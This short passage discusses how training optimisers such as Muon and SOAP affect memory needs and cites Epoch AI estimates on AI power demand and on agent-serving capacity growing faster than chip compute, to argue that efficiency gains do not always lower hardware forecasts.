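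Muon would slightly reduce the memory needed for training, since it stores about half as much optimiser state as AdamW for each weight matrix, while SOAP stores more. Neither affects the memory needed to serve a finished model or how much people use it. Epoch AI estimated that AI's power demand was split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference, so a large part of any hardware forecast doesn't depend on the training optimiser.

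Recent experience with serving models suggests that better efficiency doesn't always justify a lower hardware forecast. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while the computing power of its chips grew 2.6x. Each unit of computing power could therefore do nearly 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. Even with this gain, Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply.
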